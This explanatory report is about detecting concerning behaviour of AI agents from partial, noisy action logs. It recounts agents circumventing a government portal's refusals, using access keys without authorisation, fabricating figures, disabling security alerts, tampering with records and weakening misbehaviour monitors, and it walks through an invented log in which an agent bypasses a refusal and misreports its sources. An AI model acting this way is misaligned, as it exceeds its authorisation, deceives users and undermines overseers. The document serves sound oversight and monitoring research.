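# Detecting concerning behaviour in deployed AI agents from partial and noisy action logs

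## What an action log contains and what a detector does with it

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, that carries out a task by calling tools such as a command line, a web browser, a file store or a database. One attempt by an agent at one task is a run, which research papers often call a trajectory. Each step in a run is one action by the agent together with what the environment returned, such as a web page, an error message or the contents of a file. The action log is the stored record of these steps. Agents already produce more activity than people can review by hand, as The Indian Express reports, so companies increasingly rely on detectors. A detector, also called a monitor or a guard in papers, takes a log as input and outputs a risk score or an alarm.

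### The Medicare portal case

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an agent that OpenAI was running internally accessed an Australian government website without permission. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence of events from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. Someone had asked the agent to research medical spending. It tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's universal health insurance scheme, and obtained both public and non-public data. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters that the agent found a way round the portal's repeated refusals.

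The damage was small. The portal holds only aggregated figures on healthcare use, and OpenAI said in a statement reported in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* that the agent reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, with no evidence of access to patient records. No one had told the agent to target the portal. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI says the events happened during internal training and evaluation, and concedes that the models were not authorised to do what they did.

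The log below follows the outline of the Medicare case, but every site, request and reply in it is invented. The user's request is "Compile public spending on prescription medicines by state, 2015 to 2025, with sources."

| Step | Action of the agent | What the environment returned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches the web for medicine spending by state | A list of statistics sites |
| 2 | Opens the public tables of a health institute | National totals, no figures by state |
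| 3 | Requests the institute's unpublished state dataset | Refused: approved researchers only |
| 4 | Opens the statistics portal of a second agency | A public reporting page |
| 5 | Runs the public report on spending by state | Figures for 2015 to 2021 |
| 6 | Requests the portal's internal files for 2022 to 2025 | Refused: not authorised |
| 7 | Requests the same files by another route, which the portal fails to block | Internal file names and the missing figures |
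| 8 | Sends the user a full table and credits all of it to public reports | End of run |

Most of these steps are routine and are what the user wanted. Step 3 is also hard to object to, since people often ask for datasets they turn out not to be entitled to. The problem is the sequence from step 6 to step 7, and a reader who saw step 7 without the refusal before it might take it for another successful download. Chetan Arora, a software and cybersecurity academic at Monash University, made the same point about the real case to The Indian Express, saying that a denial followed by a second attempt along a different path should have counted as a red flag rather than background noise.

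Real logs can contain much more than this table. Some include the model's written reasoning before each action. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The AI safety research organisation METR investigated the attack using about 1,300 transcripts, each containing the actions and reasoning from a single run, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted to a shared message board (METR, 2026). A log of one run would not normally include what other agents wrote elsewhere, so even a complete log may not explain why an agent acted as it did.

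### What counts as concerning

Concerning behaviour means actions outside what the user or the operator authorised, or deception about such actions, whether or not harm followed. The operator is the company or person running the agent. In the invented log, step 7 and the false credit in step 8 both meet this definition. The Medicare case does too, however little the agent took.

Six kinds of concerning behaviour come up often. An OpenAI post on how it measures alignment, meaning how far a model behaves as intended, covers all six in its list of what the company tests for. The six incident reports that accompanied OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* in September 2026 include real examples of several.

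- Exceeding permissions: the agent uses access that nobody gave it. In one of the six incidents, as ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* recounts, a model looking up earnings figures used access keys without authorisation.
- Circumventing a refusal: the agent meets an explicit "no" and reaches the same end another way, as at the Medicare portal.
- Destructive actions: the agent deletes, overwrites or breaks something it had no instruction to touch. An agent that clears disk space by wiping a colleague's archive would be an example.
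- Exposing data: the agent lets sensitive material out to people or places that should not have it, for instance by pasting customer records into a public web form.
- Misleading the user: the agent hides or misdescribes what happened. The model that used the keys still could not find the earnings figures, so it made some up and presented them as coming from the source the user had named.
- Unauthorised coordination: the agent acts on requests from other agents that it had no authority to accept, or works with them through channels the task ruled out. In another of the six incidents, agents shared files through a public hosting site although the task confined them to local files.

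A run can easily belong to two or three of these kinds, as the earnings case shows. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* uses a coarser scheme that fits the two halves of the definition. It collects 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention, and grades each for overreach (how far beyond its scope the agent knowingly went) and for deception (what it did to avoid discovery). Elements of both appeared in 25 cases. That share probably does not carry over to agents in general, because METR picked the most interesting cases from its own tests and took most of the others from what companies chose to publish. Still, the collection suggests that a detector built only to spot overreach, or only to spot lies, would cover only half of the problem.

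Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* covers failures to meet user goals in general, and many of these are ordinary failures that involve no breach of authority. An agent that books the wrong flight or adds up a column wrongly has done its job badly but stayed within its limits. If the invented agent had stopped after step 6 and reported that it could find figures only up to 2021, the user would have had an incomplete table but no cause for concern.

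Incompetence is sometimes hard to distinguish from a breach of what the agent was allowed to do. ASD (2026), a notice from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, warns of specification gaming, in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically meets the objective but conflicts with what the user meant. Whether this is incompetence or a breach depends on the shortcut. OpenAI describes an agent that was told to send no Slack messages, took this to include monitoring notifications, and switched off security alerts. This looks like a misunderstanding, but nobody had authorised the agent to disable security alerts. The definition used here is based on what the agent did and what it was allowed to do, because a log gives better evidence of actions than of intentions, so it counts this case as concerning.

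This depends heavily on knowing what the agent was allowed to do. In Arora's view, a monitoring system "can only be as good as the boundary it checks against", and he adds that many organisations deploy agents without writing that boundary down. In the invented log, the two refusals supply the boundary. Without them, a detector would have to guess from the wording of the request whether the agent was allowed to use internal files.

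Misuse is a separate case, in which a person tells an agent to do something harmful, such as break into a portal, and the agent obeys. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the Medicare breach was accidental, but that other people might use agents to do the same thing on purpose. The steps in the log could look identical in both cases, with only the request at the top differing. A detector that never receives the request therefore has little chance of distinguishing an agent that broke in without being told to from one that obeyed a malicious user.

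### After the fact, or in time

A detector's input can be the log of a finished run or only a prefix, the part of the run that has happened so far. It usually outputs a number, higher for riskier runs, and raises an alarm when that number crosses a threshold. Some detectors return only a verdict. An alarm is useful only if it can lead to a response. The Indian Express lists the usual options: block the proposed action, pause the agent, revoke its access to tools, or pass the decision to a human reviewer.

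In the Medicare case, detection came after the fact and was slow. According to Information Age, OpenAI's security team had documented the incident internally by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a retrospective review that spanned "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September. Staff there noticed the email the next day and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. Kwon agreed at the inquiry that the breach might never have come to light without that email. A review of this kind cannot return what the agent took, but the agency can fix the vulnerability and the developer gains a confirmed example to learn from.

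To give early warning, a detector has to work from the part of the log recorded so far. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, defines real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that tracks an agent's behaviour as it unfolds, flags anomalies, and either halts the agent or escalates to a human. The case for it is strongest when an action can't be undone, and Partnership on AI gives financial transfers, deleted records and sent messages as examples. In a simple version, a second AI model reviews the agent's proposed actions before they run and asks a person to check any that look harmful. METR described this design and several ways it can fail. An action may fall outside the monitor's criteria, never reach the monitor or get past it, and the human reviewer may wrongly clear it.

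Lead time is the number of steps or minutes between an alarm and the harmful action it warns of. In the invented log, the harmful action is step 7, so an alarm straight after step 6 has a lead time of one step. That is enough for an automatic block but probably not for a person to open and read the log. An alarm after step 3 would give four steps, but by then the agent has only requested a dataset and been refused. A detector that raised an alarm at every refused request would mostly interrupt harmless runs.

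### Counting hits and misses

Measuring how good a detector is requires a set of runs whose true status is known. Suppose a detector scores 1,000 finished runs, 20 of which are concerning. These numbers are also invented, and the share of concerning runs was chosen for easy arithmetic, not as an estimate of real traffic.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerning runs | 16 | 4 | 20 |
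| Harmless runs | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all runs that are concerning, 20 of 1,000, or 2%. Recall is the share of concerning runs that raise an alarm, 16 of 20, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless runs that raise an alarm, 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, 16 of 65, or about 25%, so a reviewer who opens every flagged run will find nothing wrong in about three out of four.

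Precision is low because harmless runs outnumber concerning ones 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces a pile of false alarms. If r is recall, f the false positive rate and b the base rate, then

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

If the base rate falls from 2% to 0.2% while the detector's recall and false positive rate stay the same, precision drops from 25% to about 3%. If the base rate is raised to 20%, as the builder of a test set might do to get enough examples, precision rises to 80%. A precision figure therefore means very little without the base rate.

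F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, or 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Here it is 0.38. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so high recall cannot make up for poor precision. Many papers report macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the unsafe and safe classes. The safe class is easy in this example, with an F1 of 0.97, which raises macro-F1 to 0.67 for the same 65 alarms. Accuracy makes the detector look better still, at 94.7% of runs, but a detector that never raised an alarm would be right on 98%.

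All of these figures depend on the threshold. Raising it reduces false alarms but misses more concerning runs. Two common measures avoid the need to choose a threshold by summarising performance across all of them.

AUROC is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen concerning run scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1, regardless of the base rate.

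AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. A detector that guesses at random gets an AUPRC of about the base rate, 0.02 in the example, so AUPRC is much more sensitive than AUROC to false alarms when concerning runs are rare.

### Gaps, doubtful labels and rare cases

The confusion table assumes complete logs, correct labels and enough concerning runs to count. In practice each of these assumptions tends to fail.

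Records have gaps. METR found that, even with access to OpenAI's data, its datasets missed a small fraction of the communication and activity in the Hugging Face attack. If step 6 is missing from the invented log, there is no record of the refusal, and step 7 appears harmless.

Labels are unreliable, partly because reasonable people disagree about them. In September 2026 Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, described the agent's contact with the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare as "entirely normal", Information Age reported at the time. According to the magazine's December timeline, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the same institute. Both accounts can be true because the attempt failed, but readers would disagree about whether to label that activity safe. The volume of logs also leads to errors, because METR had to hand much of its reading to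 AI agents that it called often unreliable.

Concerning runs are rare. OpenAI notes that some consequential failures may be too rare to appear in routine traffic, and that its monitors may miss some misbehaviour. That leaves few confirmed examples for training or testing a detector. With only 20 concerning runs in the table above, one extra miss lowers recall by five percentage points.

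## What is missing from the records and why it matters

The invented portal log contains all eight steps, but real logs are seldom that complete. *Auditable Agents* (2026), a paper on reconstructing what agents did from the evidence they leave, treats missing, redacted or detached logs as a structural feature of real deployments. A detector can score only what the log contains, so these gaps limit its performance however well it is designed.

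### How a log becomes partial

Some records are incomplete because the run has not finished. The steps that would settle whether the agent's behaviour is concerning have not happened yet, so scoring the run from its steps so far is a separate problem.

Finished runs lose steps too. *AgentMark* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) names incomplete logging, execution failures and deletion by the platform as causes. Agentverse, a platform that hosts agents, is designed to keep only a rolling window of recent log lines and no searchable history, according to *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026). An investigation that began weeks after the event, as in the Medicare case, might find nothing left. The surviving steps may also be unrepresentative. *Auditable Agents*, quoted in *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (Solozobov, 2026), says records tend to be thin for error paths,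 retries, fallbacks, approvals and handoffs between agents. Steps 6 and 7 of the invented log, a refusal and a second attempt, are records of this kind.

Long runs create another gap, because a language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. The harness (the software that runs the model and its tools) therefore summarises or drops older steps. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026) warn in *Agent System Operations*, a survey of how to monitor and repair agents, that this can discard early but important instructions. A log that stores only what the model had in view will be missing the same material. If the harness summarised the invented run after step 6, "Refused: not authorised" might become "2022 to 2025 not yet found", and neither the agent nor the detector would still have the refusal.

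Operators also withhold material on purpose, because logs contain user data. Redaction can remove the evidence along with the private details. If an operator blanks out the file names in step 7, that step looks much like the public report in step 5. The model's reasoning may also be unavailable. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) points out that some providers return it encrypted, which leaves a log of actions without the reasoning behind them.

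Bühler and colleagues describe a less obvious gap. An agent's log records nothing smaller than one action, so when the agent runs a script, the log includes the command but not the files the script opens or the sites it contacts. In one harmless run, code that checked seven article titles appeared as a single action, while the operating system recorded 35 connections to a bibliographic database. A harmful script would also appear as a single action. The same gap occurs on a larger scale when an agent starts whole jobs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* reports several cases in which OpenAI monitored an agent but not the deployment that the agent launched.

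Finally, the record may be split among several companies. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, give the example of a bank whose agents verify identities and pull credit histories. Even if the bank paid to log everything, much of the data would be held by other companies that do not share it. Similarly, in the Medicare case, OpenAI had the agent's log and Services Australia had the portal.

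### Noise in what remains

Even the steps that reach the log can be misleading if their timestamps put them in the wrong order. Wang and colleagues describe a scheduling agent that should cancel a patient's appointment only after confirming a new one. If it cancels first, every call still succeeds, and only the sequence shows the mistake. If the log merges records from two machines whose clocks differ by a few seconds, it can hide such a mistake or make a correct run look wrong. In the invented log, a clock error that put step 7 ahead of step 6 would make a circumvented refusal look like a successful download followed by an unrelated refusal. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites work in which missing approvals and timestamps limited automatic checks of rules like the scheduling agent's.

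Duplicate events cause a similar confusion. A harness may resend a request after a timeout, or two logging tools may each record the same call. A detector that counts refusals would then misclassify a single attempt as persistence. Deleting every repeated line would also remove real repeated attempts, which are part of what the detector is meant to find.

Ordinary tool errors can look like misconduct. In a sample log from Wang and colleagues, one agent writes a refund decision with a field called "reason", but the refund system requires "refund reason code" and rejects the request. A competent agent would correct the field and try again. The log would then show a denial followed by a second attempt, the pattern that Arora called a red flag in the Medicare case. The refund system returned status code 400, which marks a malformed request, whereas 403 marks a forbidden one. A log that records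 only "failed" doesn't show which of these occurred.

Inconsistent log formats also cause errors. One framework might store a refusal as an error code, while another might store it as a sentence in the tool's output. A parser written for the first format would record the second as a success, and the detector's score would not reveal the mistake.

### A run seen in part

Huang and colleagues give a simple model of missing records. A run has steps 1 to T, and the reader sees only a subset I of them. Under random erasure, each step goes missing with probability ρ, so about (1 − ρ)T steps survive. Under truncation, the reader sees only a prefix, I = {1, …, τ} with τ < T. They built the model for watermarking, which hides an identifier in an agent's choices so that someone can later prove where a run came from, but it fits detection equally well.

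Small losses hurt detection more than their size suggests, because recognising a breach can depend on several steps. If it takes k particular steps, and each step is erased independently with probability ρ, all k survive with probability (1 − ρ)ᵏ. The breach in the invented example needs steps 6 and 7, which both survive in 81% of cases when 10% of steps are erased at random. A pattern spread over five steps survives intact in 59% of cases. Truncation has a different effect, because a log cut after step 6 keeps the refusal but loses the breach every time.

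The model also applies to sampling, which Srikumar and Nguyen recommend to save money. They cite network security, where operators may log one packet in every 1,000. If an agent's steps were sampled individually at that rate, the log would keep both step 6 and step 7 in about one run in a million. Keeping one whole run in 1,000 costs about the same and leaves each kept run readable, but it misses 999 of every 1,000 concerning runs.

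When whole runs are missing, arithmetic still sets limits on what could be in them. Let m be the share of runs without a log and p the share of logged runs that are concerning. Then

(1 − m)p ≤ true base rate ≤ (1 − m)p + m.

If 10% of runs are unlogged and 1% of logged runs are concerning, the true share of concerning runs lies between 0.9% and 10.9%. The lower bound assumes that every unlogged run was harmless, and the upper bound assumes that every one was concerning. The interval is as wide as the share of runs that are unlogged, so collecting millions more runs with the same gap would not narrow it. Cutting the gap to 1% would narrow the interval to between 0.99% and 1.99%.

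The alternative is to learn or assume something about the missing runs. If an operator assumes that unlogged runs are at most five times as likely to be concerning as logged ones, the upper end drops to 1.4%. Checking some of the unlogged runs is better than relying on an assumption. If the operator can reconstruct a random 300 of them from another source and finds nothing concerning, the rate among unlogged runs is below about 1%, with 95% confidence, and the upper end falls to roughly 1.0%.

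### Gaps that depend on what the agent did

Random gaps mostly make estimates less precise, but gaps that depend on behaviour bias them. If 100 logs are removed at random from the earlier table of 1,000 runs, 20 of them concerning, then on average 18 concerning runs remain among 900, still 2%. If the missing logs are instead 10 concerning runs and 90 harmless ones, the operator sees the same 10% gap, but the logged base rate falls to 1.1%. If the detector then catches 8 of the 10 remaining concerning runs, its measured recall is 80%, while its real recall is 40% (8 of 20). Training the next detector on those logs would make matters worse, because it would learn only from misbehaviour that leaves a good record.

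Statisticians call data missing not at random when the chance that a record is missing depends on what it would have shown. This can happen without any intent on the agent's part. An agent that wipes the wrong disk may wipe its own log with it, and an agent that works through scripts leaves a less detailed record than one that works step by step. Some gaps may also be deliberate. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) says some OpenAI models tried to conceal misconduct by tampering with records of their actions. *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports OpenAI's October 2026 disclosure that agents had weakened an internal system for flagging misbehaviour.

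A gap in a log can itself be evidence of concerning behaviour, so a detector could reasonably raise the score of a run whose log stops short. But most such gaps will come from crashes and timeouts, so flagging every one would produce many false positives.

### Actions that a gate blocked

Oversight also creates gaps, because an approval gate stops a risky action before it runs. Had a gate blocked step 7 of the invented log, the log would show the request but not whether the portal would have released the files. An operator who counts every blocked action as a prevented harm is treating the gate's guesses as confirmed outcomes, and a detector trained on those counts would learn the gate's mistakes. A reviewer could read the whole record and still not find the answer, so this gap differs from a label that is missing because nobody reviewed the run.

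In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) work out what logs can establish about a gate that is not yet in place. In their set-up, a second model gives each proposed action a risk score. A stopping gate ends the run at the first score above a threshold, while a retry gate blocks that action and lets the agent continue. The log comes from runs with no effective gate, so every proposed action went ahead.

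Their toy example has four steps, with scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30. With a threshold of 0.94, the new gate would act at the third step. If it stops the run there, it prevents any harm at the fourth step but not at the second. We can therefore work out which harm the gate would have prevented, as long as the log records when harm occurred. If the gate instead lets the agent retry, we can't tell from the log what would happen next, because no logged run includes an action taken after a refusal.

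So every logged run falls into one of three groups. If a run never triggers the gate, the operator can read its outcome directly from the log. If it ends at the gate, its outcome depends on how the operator counts stopped runs. If it continues past a refusal, the operator can get only a worst case and a best case from the log, much like the bound above. This assumes that nothing else about the system changes and that the agent does not behave differently because it expects the gate.

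Zhao and colleagues tried this on 7,200 logged runs of an agent in a bash sandbox, an isolated command-line environment. They defined harm as breaking a written policy. For two retry gates, they compared the bounds from the log with reruns of only the blocked runs, restarted from saved copies of the sandbox, and with live tests with the gates switched on.

| | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the gate blocks something | 14% | 41% |
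| Harm rate, bounds from the log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Harm rate, after rerunning the blocked runs | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Harm rate, live test | 28.8% | 16.5% |

The rule, set in advance, was to approve a gate if harm was at most 25% and task success at least 37%, with statistical margins on both. The log alone could not decide either case, because both harm intervals included 25%. The reruns and the live tests both led to rejecting gate 1 and approving gate 2. The reruns used half the agent calls that a live test would need to reach both decisions reliably. Treating each refusal as if it had ended the run would have put harm for gate 1 at 24.45% and led to its approval.

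A single missing field can matter as much as missing runs. On 300 held-out runs with a stopping gate, Zhao and colleagues could certify a harm rate of at most 6.4% when the log recorded harm at each step. Without that field, the lowest upper bound they could certify was 15.9%, because the log did not distinguish harm before the stop from harm after it. Longer runs add to the problem for retry gates. When they allowed runs of up to 40 steps, the share of runs that never triggered the gate fell from 77% to 57%, and the log's bounds on harm widened to between 4.3% and 47.3%.

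Old logs transferred badly to new conditions. A new model reproduced none of 99 logged runs, so replaying those logs could not establish anything about the new model. When the researchers told the agent about the gate, it abandoned more runs than predicted from the logs. All of these agents were honest, came from a single model family and did not try to evade oversight. If an agent did try, the first assumption to fail would probably be that it does not anticipate the gate.

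### How much the gaps cost a detector

Solozobov tries to measure whether a record is good enough to reconstruct the decision that a safety claim depends on. That requires knowing, among other things, what the agent did, what permissions it had and what the monitor could see. Scores on twelve fields ranged from 0.458 to 0.833 across four sets of records that looked alike. None of the records met the conditions for replaying a decision under changed permissions or monitoring. In an artificial pair of logs, extra recording raised the score from 0.542 to 0.667, enough to pass a release check that the raw log failed.

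This is limited evidence about differences between agent frameworks, because the only real framework involved was the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect, and the other inputs were generic files. An earlier pilot by Solozobov found differences across six vendors' toolkits, but it used one annotator and one example per case. Neither study measures how much worse a detector performs when the score is low.

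Two experiments tested the detection of reward hacking when part of the record is missing. Reward hacking means passing a task's checks without doing the task as intended. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) gave such runs to GPT-5.4 in three versions: complete, with the reasoning rewritten to remove open mention of the hack, and with all the agent's commentary removed, leaving only actions and results. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) also removed the commentary but used a much smaller detector, a classifier on top of a text encoder.

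| Detector | Input | AUROC | Recall at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Complete log | 0.97 | 82% |
| GPT-5.4 | Reasoning rewritten | 0.95 | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | Actions and results only | 0.92 | 44% |
| Small classifier | Log with reasoning | 0.95 | 83% |
| Small classifier | Actions and results only | 0.62 | 9% |

The last column is closer to what an operator would experience than AUROC, which falls by a seemingly modest amount for GPT-5.4. In the earlier example of 1,000 runs with 20 concerning ones, GPT-5.4 would catch about 9 without the commentary, down from about 16, with the same 49 false alarms. The small classifier would catch fewer than two. It had evidently learnt to rely more on the agent's explanations than on its actions. To match GPT-5.4's 44% detection rate without the commentary, it would have to flag 29% of legitimate runs.

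In the GPT-5.4 results, the average score of the legitimate runs is identical to four decimal places in all three conditions, so apparently only the hacking runs had their commentary removed. A real gap would also affect legitimate runs, which could raise or lower the false positive rate. Both experiments also remove one kind of content completely. Neither drops random steps or cuts the log short, so they provide little evidence about those kinds of gaps.

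### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct fix for unrecorded scripts is to record activity at the operating system level. AgentSpy runs the agent in an isolated virtual machine and logs when the agent, or anything it launches, starts a program, opens a file or makes a network connection. It then applies fixed rules to detect prohibited actions, such as reading private keys. To test it, Bühler and colleagues planted malicious instructions in the guidance files that agents load for a task. The agent carried out the harmful behaviour in 18 runs, and the rules caught 14 of them. The four missed runs all involved one type of attack, whose effects stayed inside the agent's permitted workspace until later.

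The rules raised no alarm in the other 32 runs, but with so few runs the actual false positive rate could still be close to 9%. The researchers also found no significant slowdown, though with ten runs per condition they could have detected only a large one. Recording at this level also revealed behaviour that test results don't show. Among 88 combinations of task and model in which every run passed its tests, 16 included activity unrelated to the task, and in six of those the agent had read the test files.

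Operating-system records can only supplement the agent's application log, because they don't contain the request or the agent's reasoning. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored 4,047 runs using the application log, the operating-system records, and both together. Each source missed some attacks that the other could identify, and the combination generally did best. However, a run counted as malicious only if a rule found the attack's effect in the captured evidence, so an attack that left no trace in either source would not have counted as a miss.

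Recording system events produces a lot of data and requires control over the agent's environment. King and colleagues recorded about 3,500 events per run on average, and someone has to work out which events belong to which agent. They solved this by giving every run its own container, and found no mix-ups in a check of 30 runs. Their method does not cover agents on shared machines without containers, agents already running when recording starts, or agents built into desktop applications. These groups may account for a large share of everyday use.

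Common log formats address the parsing errors. *AgentTrace* (2026) adds structured records to an agent without changing its code and passes them to OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for reporting what software does. Srikumar and Nguyen want an industry-wide format that covers which model ran, which tools it used and what data it touched, with rules on access and retention from the start. They concede that agreement will take time. A standard also determines what everyone leaves out, and one that didn't include the timing of harm would have lost the field that mattered so much to Zhao and colleagues.

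Joining an agent's log to network records, or to the records of the service it contacted, can fill gaps that neither source could fill alone. The join requires a shared identifier for the run. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes a shared identifier for every decision inside an organisation, with cryptographic protection against later edits. Between organisations, the obstacles are as much legal and commercial as technical, because a joined record exposes customers' data to more people.

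In the five-plane design, an auditor can also use the links between records to see which ones are missing. Simple markers would help identify some of these missing records: a number on every step, a closing entry for every run, and a note wherever someone redacted or summarised. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* proposes records at the moments when a harness summarises context, merges memories or rolls back to an earlier state. Markers do not recover lost content, but they show an operator that a gap exists and how large it is. Without that size, the operator does not know the m in the bound.

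All of these remedies require storing more data, and Srikumar and Nguyen consider it impractical to keep every model call, reasoning step and tool call. They suggest heavier logging for riskier deployments, so an agent checking loan applications would be logged in more detail than one summarising meetings. This is sensible, but it makes the gaps in the records depend on someone's forecast of where problems will occur. A request to research medical spending, for example, is unlikely to have been rated high-risk.

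## How a detector turns a log into a risk score

Detectors range from a simple text search to a classifier that reads a neural network's internal activations. They differ in what log data they need, how much someone must know about the misbehaviour beforehand, and how they fail.

### Keyword and rule checks

A keyword check searches the log for fixed strings, such as a deletion command or the phrase "not authorised". A rule check tests a condition on the log's fields. For the invented portal log, a rule might match when the environment refuses a request for a resource and the agent later obtains the same resource. The rule takes the type, target and result of each step as input and returns a match or no match, so a reviewer can see exactly what caused the alarm.

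This rule would raise an alarm at step 7, when the agent gets the files by another route. The keyword "not authorised" would match every refusal, harmless or not. Neither check would detect the agent's false claim in step 8 that its figures came from public reports, because that requires comparing the claim with the figures' actual source.

Rules fail when the log does not have the form that their author expected. If the second request gave the files a different name, the rule above would not match. The author also has to think of the misbehaviour in advance. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) argues that comprehensive rules take a lot of manual work and still leave gaps. The attacks that AgentSpy's rules missed fell into such a gap.

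### A general language model as judge

An operator can instead give a general-purpose language model the log and a definition of unsafe behaviour, and ask it for a verdict or a score. Such a judge needs no training examples or fixed log format. It could also compare the claim in step 8 with the download in step 7.

Its main weakness is that it can miss misbehaviour its instructions do not describe. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, showed Claude Opus 4.6 an action in which a coding agent looked up the official solution in a project's version history, which reduced the test to copying. The model called this routine investigation and recognised the problem only after the researchers gave it a report describing the loophole.

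Adding examples to a judge's instructions has mixed effects. Zhong and colleagues tested this on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that agents can pass only by cheating. They added six examples of cheating to a prompt that already told the judge to look for it. At a 5% false positive rate, recall rose from 36% to 44% for GPT-4.1 but fell from 86% to 58% for GPT-5.4-mini. They suggest that the examples may have made the stronger model focus on particular tricks. An operator who updates a judge's instructions after an incident should therefore retest the judge on older cases.

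Some monitors also become less accurate on long logs. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on artificial agent runs of 2 to 64 turns. Two that were nearly perfect on short runs were barely better than chance on long ones, and their scores on short runs did not predict this drop.

### Guard models trained on labelled runs

A guard model is a language model that developers have fine-tuned, or trained further, to label content as safe or unsafe. Many guards were trained on chat messages and do badly on agent runs. *AgentDoG* (2026) reports that LlamaGuard3-8B caught only 6.8% of the unsafe runs in the ATBench benchmark. The AgentDoG guard, from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, was trained on complete agent runs.

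AgentDoG takes a task definition, the run and the required output format as input, and outputs "safe" or "unsafe". A run counts as unsafe if at least one step is unsafe. A separate version identifies the source of the risk, the type of failure and the resulting harm. On ATBench, it identified the source correctly in 82% of unsafe runs but the type of failure in only 32%, so a reviewer could not rely on it to explain how the agent failed.

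The training runs are synthetic. For each one, a planner picks a risk source, a failure mode and a harm, and decides whether the agent will fall for the risk or handle it properly. It then drafts a sequence of steps using tools from a library of about 10,000, and other components write the messages. This produced over 100,000 runs, of which about 52% passed quality checks. The researchers fine-tuned several small models on those runs, adjusting each model to make the correct label more probable given the run.

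The first version of ATBench has 500 runs from the same pipeline, though with different tools. The 4-billion-parameter AgentDoG classified 92.8% of them correctly, compared with 90.0% for GPT-5.2 as a judge. Both did much worse on a later version with 1,000 runs. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) reports 64.0% for the original AgentDoG, 69.0% for GPT-5.2 and 73.7% for GPT-5.4.

The original AgentDoG still caught 89% of the unsafe runs in the larger set, but its precision of 59% implies that it also flagged about 60% of the safe ones. GPT-5.4 flagged about 40% of the safe runs. The safe runs often contain a risk that the agent handled properly, so false alarms would probably be less common in routine traffic.

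The newer guard writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict and was trained on about 1,000 runs. The researchers chose these by estimating how much training on each candidate would improve the model's judgements on a small set of target cases. The main 4-billion-parameter version reached 72.4% on the larger ATBench, and the best variant reached 78.4%. Careful selection seems able to make up for having far fewer training runs, though the newer guard also has a newer base model.

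*TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses breaches whose evidence is spread across a long run. One copy of a model condenses the run into 16 vectors, and another copy reads the full run and those vectors, then outputs a probability that the run is unsafe. On the ASSEBench benchmark, this was 5 to 13 percentage points more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning, depending on the base model. On R-Judge, which has shorter runs, the gain was only 1 to 3 points.

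### TACIT, a probe on internal activations

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input instead of the model's written answer. Jiao and Anderson (2026) built a detector of this kind, called TACIT, in *Agent Safety from Within*.

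TACIT first renders the run as text in the chat format of an open model such as Qwen3-4B. The text includes the system prompt, the tool descriptions and each message in order, marked with its role. The model then processes this text once, without generating a reply. This produces a vector of 2,560 activations for each token at layer l.

Runs differ in length, so TACIT pools these vectors into one of fixed size. It can take the vector of the last token, which depends on all the text before it, or the average over all tokens, or join the two together. It then rescales each number using its mean and spread across the training runs. Call the result x. The risk score is

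s = σ(u · x + c), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here u contains one learnt weight for each number in x, and c is a constant. The function σ turns the weighted sum into a probability. A sum of 0 gives 0.5, a sum of 2 gives 0.88 and a sum of −1 gives 0.27. TACIT labels a run unsafe if the score reaches 0.5.

Jiao and Anderson fitted the weights by logistic regression, with a penalty on large weights to limit overfitting, and left the language model unchanged. The safe and unsafe classes of every benchmark counted equally in the fit, so that large benchmarks did not dominate.

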